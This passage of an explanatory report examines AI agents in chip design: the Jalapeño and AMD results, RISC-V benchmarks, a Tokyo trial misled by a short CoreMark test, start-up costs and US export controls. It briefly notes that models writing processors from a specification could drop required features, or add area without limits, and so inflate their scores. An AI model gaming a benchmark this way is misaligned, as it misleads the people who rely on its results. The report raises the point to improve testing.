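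| AMD flagship GPU blocks | Up to 14% better PPA | Comparison of designs | Some changes in recent tape-outs, others planned for later versions |
| AMD next-generation CPU blocks | Single-digit percentage improvement in PPA | Comparison of designs, validated by AMD | None reported |

Tests on manufactured Jalapeño chips can confirm that the new circuits work, but directly measuring the area saved would require a second chip with the old circuits. The 13% and 10% savings are therefore still design estimates, and they apply only to the standard cells in two units. If the vector unit's cells took up a tenth of the die, for example, shrinking them by 13% would free 1.3% of the die. In OpenAI's August comparison, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as rival systems, but this is weak evidence of the edits' effect because the result also reflects the chip's memory, network and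 overall architecture.

The AMD result is the stronger evidence that agents can improve on expert work, because another company chose to put some of the changes into products. But 14% is the best case, and the report does not give the weights behind it or break it down by power, speed and area. 凤凰网科技 also cautions that a gain in selected blocks does not fully carry over to a whole GPU or CPU.

### How OpenAI tested its models on RISC-V processors

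AMD's and OpenAI's designs are secret, but OpenAI also ran a benchmark on two open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Both are small 32-bit designs for RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company can use in its processors. In one task, a model received the processor's RTL and tried to increase its throughput, the amount of work the processor completes in a given time. In the other, the model received a written specification and had to write the RTL from scratch.

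The benchmark covered five models and 9,881 scored runs under various token limits. If the runs were split evenly, each combination of model, task and processor would have nearly 500, so a few lucky attempts are unlikely to have decided the averages. At a comparable budget of about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average improvement score on both processors. Its average on PicoRV32 was about twice that of the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

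All five models scored higher when they wrote a processor from scratch than when they improved an existing one. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged over 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex. OpenAI converted the raw results to a common scale, but 凤凰网科技 does not explain the conversion, so a score of 0.75 does not necessarily mean 75% of an expert's performance.

OpenAI acknowledges that the higher scores may be misleading because a model starting from the specification could leave out some additional instructions or performance counters, which engineers use to find where a program loses time. Leaving out features can make a processor easier to speed up, but a customer may need them. OpenAI says future tests need stricter functional requirements, limits on area, and timing checks after physical synthesis. Without an area limit, a model can increase throughput by adding hardware, and without the later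 timing checks, a design may get credit for a clock speed that its finished layout cannot reach.

### A short test that picked the slower processor

A performance test that is too short can mislead an agent, even when the processor has every required feature. This happened in the Tokyo trial, where agents turned a simple RISC-V processor into one that can handle up to three instructions at once and run them out of order. The researchers measured speed with CoreMark, a standard program that repeats the same set of calculations many times.

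One version of a processor design had new circuits for predicting which instructions would come next. It needed fewer clock cycles than the previous version in a test of 10 CoreMark iterations, so an agent relying on that test would have kept it. Over 8,000 iterations, it needed 9.98% more cycles.

An agent examined the run one iteration at a time and found that the new version used 2.62% fewer cycles up to iteration 237. At iteration 238 the new version abruptly slowed down, and it used 10.29% more cycles from there to iteration 2,000, where the detailed measurement ended. If the slowdown continued at that rate, the new version would use about 9.9% more cycles in total over 8,000 iterations, which is close to the measured result.

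The cause was a predictor that decides whether an instruction reading from memory must wait for earlier writes. If the processor reads too early, it has to repeat the read, and the predictor then makes that instruction wait in future. Here the instruction waited every time, so it never failed again, and the predictor never received the signal it needed to update. The processor still calculated the right answers, so even a perfect check of its results would have missed the problem.

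The agents compared several repairs and chose to clear the predictor's entry after a failed read instead of storing an instruction to wait. With this change, the abrupt slowdown no longer appeared in a 400-iteration simulation. The final processor includes the repair and completed the full 8,000 iterations on the FPGA.

Testing on the FPGA made long runs practical. A full CoreMark evaluation took 24.5 minutes on the FPGA, including the time to build the design for it, compared with 3.91 hours in simulation. The agents used two FPGA runs to reject the slower version, and the full simulation confirmed their decision more than three hours later. Itoh and Kadomoto tested correctness by comparing each completed instruction with a software model of the processor, and did not report a formal proof.

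A human set the goals, suggested major changes such as out-of-order execution, approved the work and decided when to stop. According to the records, for three of the improvements in the final processor, the human sent the coordinating model 11 messages, and the model issued 18 tasks and 24 reviews to other agents. Those agents ran 115 simulations and produced 29 candidate designs, only two of which reached the FPGA board.

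The finished Tokyo processor scored 5.61 CoreMark iterations per second for each megahertz, 12% above the published figure for NaxRiscv, an open-source design. It also used more than twice as many FPGA logic elements, about 30,300 against 13,300. At their reported clock speeds, NaxRiscv would complete about 778 iterations per second and the Tokyo processor about 731. NaxRiscv's figures come from a faster grade of FPGA and different software settings, so neither performance comparison establishes which design is better.

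## Do the tools make it easier for newcomers and Chinese firms to design chips?

The Tokyo team ran its processor on an FPGA, which is sold ready-made. A newcomer that wants to sell its own chip also has to license software and circuit blocks, verify the design to a higher standard and pay a foundry to make the chip. AI lowers some of these costs and raises others.

### What a newcomer pays for

Suppose a start-up has $100 million for its first chip on an advanced process. The split below is invented, and real budgets vary widely, but it shows how much a saving on engineers reduces the total cost. The third column uses the 30% productivity boost from Synopsys's customer results, and the fourth assumes that productivity doubles.

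| Cost in $ millions | Without AI | 30% more productive | Twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design engineers | 25 | 19 | 12.5 |
| Verification engineers | 25 | 19 | 12.5 |
| EDA licences | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Licensed circuit blocks | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Computing | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Factory access and first wafers | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 93 | 80 |

Even if every engineer did twice as much work, the start-up would save only a fifth of its budget. The saving would be a larger share of the budget for a small chip on an old process, because such a chip costs much less to manufacture.

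Licences and computing go up in this example because a search tool or agent needs them for many runs at once. The vendors may also raise prices to take part of the customer's saving, and a start-up whose foundry requires one particular signoff product has little bargaining power.

Chip companies spend about three times as much on licensed blocks as on layout software. An AI agent may be able to write the RTL for a USB controller, but customers also pay for evidence that the controller works with other companies' devices. For now, AI probably changes the cost of licensed blocks very little.

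Agents can write tests and trace failures, which could make verification much cheaper. But established companies have more trusted designs to check new ones against. AMD, for example, could compare each rewritten circuit with one it already trusted. A start-up designing its first processor has no trusted version, and any bug its tests miss could force a second tape-out, costing $50 million to $100 million.

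AI does not change the price of factory access, and the start-up Efabless shows how much that matters. For roughly $10,000 per design, it sold places on shared manufacturing runs that used free design software and SkyWater's open 130-nanometre kit. In 2023 it ran contests for circuits written with language models and had winning entries manufactured. This let people without the backing of a chip company get an AI-written design made, though only on an old process. Efabless ran out of money and closed in March 2025, when language models were getting much better at writing RTL.

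### How much Jalapeño owed to AI

Jalapeño was OpenAI's first chip. The team averaged under 100 people, took nine months from the first RTL to tape-out, and had silicon less than 20 months after starting on the architecture. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* puts the usual design time for a new chip of this kind at 18 to 24 months.

The nine months exclude a lot of work. OpenAI counts them from "initial design", while ServeTheHome, reporting on OpenAI's Hot Chips conference talk, counts them from the initial RTL. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, date the first hiring to mid-2024 and the tape-out to November 2025, about 16 months later. The nine months would have started in February 2025, after a period probably filled by hiring and early architecture work. Shan and colleagues expect most of the production in late 2027.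 On that schedule, the nine months are a little over a fifth of the time from first hire to volume production.

AI's measured contribution to the schedule is smaller still. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip*, a June 2026 blog post that draws on a Business Insider interview with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reports that the models took weeks off the schedule by improving components that engineers had already optimized. If they saved eight weeks, that would explain between an eighth and a fifth of the gap between nine months and the usual 18 to 24. The true share could be larger, because OpenAI also credits AI with shortening the loops of design, measurement and verification, but gives no figure. Nobody built the same chip without AI, so there is no direct comparison.

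Broadcom's work explains much of the rest. It supplied networking technology and what OpenAI calls silicon implementation, the work of turning a design into a manufacturable layout. Celestica contributed the boards and racks. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* describes OpenAI as doing the core design with "some help" from Broadcom, but this help covered the steps where a newcomer has the least experience. Tom's Hardware adds that Broadcom reuses logic across its customers' chips, which saves time a start-up working alone would have to spend. The figure of under 100 people probably leaves out Broadcom's engineers, so it is a poor guide to how many people it takes to make such a chip.

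OpenAI could also afford to move fast. A hundred people working for 16 months is about 133 person-years, or $67 million at an assumed $500,000 per person-year, which is about the price of one extra tape-out on a leading process. By August 2026 OpenAI already had a second version of Jalapeño in the factory, which Shan and colleagues expect to do roughly 25% more work per watt than the first. The company is aiming for 10 gigawatts of computing on its custom chips by 2029, and an order of that size gives suppliers a good reason to prioritize it. It also had its own models, including internal versions, so it did not have to buy them.

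Money and AI expertise are not enough, though. Shan and colleagues describe Meta's and Microsoft's AI chip programmes as unsuccessful despite much longer efforts, and they credit OpenAI's success to its staff and pragmatic design choices as well as its spending. Jalapeño is therefore good evidence that a rich company with an experienced partner can enter quickly, but weak evidence about whether a start-up with $100 million could do the same.

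Anthropic looks like a similar entrant. It confirmed in August that it wants to design its own chips, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Even OpenAI still depends on Nvidia, because its own chip, Jalapeño, is not designed for training models.

Established chipmakers can use the same tools, so AI can help a newcomer finish a chip without making that chip any easier to sell. OpenAI has applied its circuit work to AMD's processors too. A newcomer whose design improves by 10% may find that its competitor's has improved just as much.

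### A foundry that supplies the agent

Smaller companies may benefit more when the foundry provides design tools along with its manufacturing process. Rapidus, a government-backed Japanese company founded in 2022, is building a factory for 2-nanometre chips and has its own AI design tools, called Raads. In July 2026 it agreed to connect them to InnoStack, Cadence's agent for physical design.

Design & Reuse's *Rapidus and Cadence Partner on Agentic AI for Advanced SoC Design* describes a system that coordinates work from early architecture to signoff. Two new Rapidus tools help designers check quality and resolve problems. A foundry knows which layouts cause trouble on its process, so its agent could warn a customer about a problem a general-purpose model would miss. This would help newcomers most, since experienced teams have already learned many of these lessons from earlier chips.

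Rapidus is aiming for up to twice the usual speed, but the announcement gives no customer results. Customers will still have to pay for manufacturing and trust a foundry that has yet to produce chips in volume. A design made for its process would also need a new layout to move to TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Jalapeño.

### What US export controls cover

Chinese firms face the same costs and a set of US rules on top. The rules that matter for design have changed several times:

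| Date | US step | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Commerce Department rule | Software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, if it turns RTL into a layout or optimizes power or timing |
| December 2024 | Commerce Department rule | EDA software that the supplier knows a customer will use to design an advanced chip for manufacture in China |
| May 2025 | Letters to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens | A licence requirement for sales of EDA software to China, including ordinary products |
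| July 2025 | Withdrawal of the letters | Sales return to the earlier rules |
| November 2026 | Interim final rule | Remote access to AI computing, and manufacture of advanced chips abroad |

In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. Samsung adopted the design at 3 nanometres and TSMC at 2. TSMC's 3-nanometre processes, including the one used for Jalapeño, still use an older type of transistor, so the 2022 rule does not cover software for designing chips on them.

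The May 2025 letters went much further, but the US government withdrew them on 2 July, after less than six weeks, during a truce in its trade dispute with China. The episode gave Chinese chip companies a strong reason to try domestic software, because a supplier they relied on had been cut off with almost no notice.

Some exports broke existing rules. On 28 July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to illegally selling design tools to the National University of Defense Technology, which answers to China's Central Military Commission. The Commerce Department had put the university on its Entity List in February 2015, so Cadence needed a licence to supply it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, Cadence exported tools at least 59 times to Central South CAD Center, an alias of the university.

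Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew that the customer was the university. In May 2015 the company's head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive". University staff downloaded software from Cadence's own portals. In 2020 Cadence agreed to transfer the contracts to Phytium, a chip company closely linked to the university, and it kept supplying Phytium until February 2021. The criminal penalties were nearly $118 million and the civil penalties over $95 million, but each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, so the net total was more than $140 million.

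The case shows how hard it is to police software that customers run on their own machines. With a hosted agent, the vendor could cut off an account immediately and keep a record of what the customer had done, but a customer could still hide behind an alias.

The November 2026 rule is mostly about computing power and manufacturing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* both summarize the changes. Neither summary includes a new control on EDA software or a repeal of the 2022 and 2024 controls.

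The new rule affects chip designers mainly through foundries. When a designer without US approval orders an advanced logic chip, the foundry must presume that the chip is a restricted one for data centres. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule leaves fewer ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. The rule also requires licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The tighter foundry checks apply to designers in places that face such a requirement, so they could also affect a start-up in Kuala Lumpur with no connection to China.

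### Can Chinese firms buy the AI tools?

The 2022 rule classifies software by what it does, whether or not it uses AI. A search tool that optimizes the power of a gate-all-around chip therefore probably needs a licence, just as the underlying layout software does. An agent that writes RTL is harder to classify, because the same RTL can be used for an older or a newer manufacturing process. Chinese firms that are not on the Entity List can generally buy ordinary US design software for older processes. It is unclear how many use DSO.ai or Cerebrus, or whether Synopsys and Cadence offer their 2026 agents in China.

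Hosted agents run on someone else's server, and US officials have generally not treated using such a program as a software export if the customer doesn't download it. The November rule narrows this gap for computing power by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 Nvidia H100s. Total processing performance combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations.

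One design team would use far less than the limit, but the limit applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, so a popular service could exceed it. It is unclear from the summaries whether selling an agent's answers counts as providing computing power. The same rule drops the export category for AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That category came from a Biden-era rule that Washington never enforced.

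Company policy may matter more than export rules. OpenAI began blocking API access from China in July 2024. GPT-Synopsys will run on OpenAI's infrastructure, so if OpenAI also blocks access to it from China, Chinese firms will be unable to buy it even if export rules allow the sale. Cadence can install its agents on a customer's own servers, but sending the software to China would be an export subject to the usual classification and customer checks.

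### Whether AI can replace the missing tools

People who expect AI to weaken the controls point out that Chinese firms already have good language models. OpenAI started its circuit work with GPT-4o, and openly available Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 are much stronger. UniVista, a Shanghai company that sells verification tools, launched a design assistant based on DeepSeek's R1 model in February 2025. Agents can also help programmers write EDA software itself, which used to take large teams many years.

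The harder part is the software that evaluates an agent's circuit. If a timing tool reports a slack of 0.003 ns when the manufactured circuit would have −0.03 ns, the agent will accept a failing design, and using a better language model will not prevent this. Synopsys and Cadence have spent decades adjusting their tools to match measurements from manufactured chips. A Chinese supplier needs similar data from a foundry for every process it supports.

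The products available so far suggest that the gap depends heavily on the design step and the manufacturing process. When Empyrean, a Beijing company known for analog and display design tools, listed its shares in 2022, its circuit simulator supported 5-nanometre processes, but the rest of its analog tools went no smaller than 28 nanometres. Primarius specializes in transistor models and circuit simulation, which are useful to foundries but cover only part of the design flow. In March 2023 Huawei announced that it and Chinese partners had built EDA tools for processes of 14 nanometres and above. Researchers have used iEDA, an open-source Chinese project for physical design, to tape out chips at 110 and 28 nanometres.

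This makes the optimistic case fairly convincing for older processes. A company designing a motor controller at 28 nanometres doesn't need the best software, and an agent could make up for some of a domestic tool's weaknesses by trying more versions. Chinese suppliers may even have an advantage on China's advanced processes, because the 2024 rule limits how US companies can help with designs for those processes. The US government added Empyrean to the Entity List in December 2024, so it may struggle to get US technology, but it can still work with Chinese foundries.

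AI cannot make an old process perform like a new one. TSMC advertised about 30% less power at the same speed when it moved from 7 nanometres to 5. The best results from DSO.ai's and Cerebrus's customers cut power by a little over 8%. Four such improvements would together save 28%, but nobody has shown that a team can keep finding them in the same design. A foreign competitor could also apply the tools to a chip on the newer process and keep its lead.

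In May 2025 the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi launched the XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC manufactures at 3 nanometres. The chip shows that a Chinese newcomer could get the software, process design kit and factory capacity for such a processor under the rules of the time. Xiaomi had spent more than 13.5 billion yuan (about $1.9 billion) over roughly four years and built a team of over 2,500 people. Its project was much broader than OpenAI's, so the team sizes are not directly comparable.

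A Chinese company could not do the same with a chip like Jalapeño. Even if it had the finished RTL and the US tools for TSMC's 3-nanometre process, tools the 2022 rule does not restrict, TSMC would need a US licence to make such a powerful AI chip for a Chinese customer. The alternative is SMIC, China's largest foundry, which has made 7-nanometre phone processors since 2023 but cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print its finest patterns. The company would have to redo the layout for SMIC's less dense process, so each chip would hold fewer circuits and use more power for the same work. An agent could speed up that redesign, but SMIC would still have to find room for the wafers in its limited advanced capacity.
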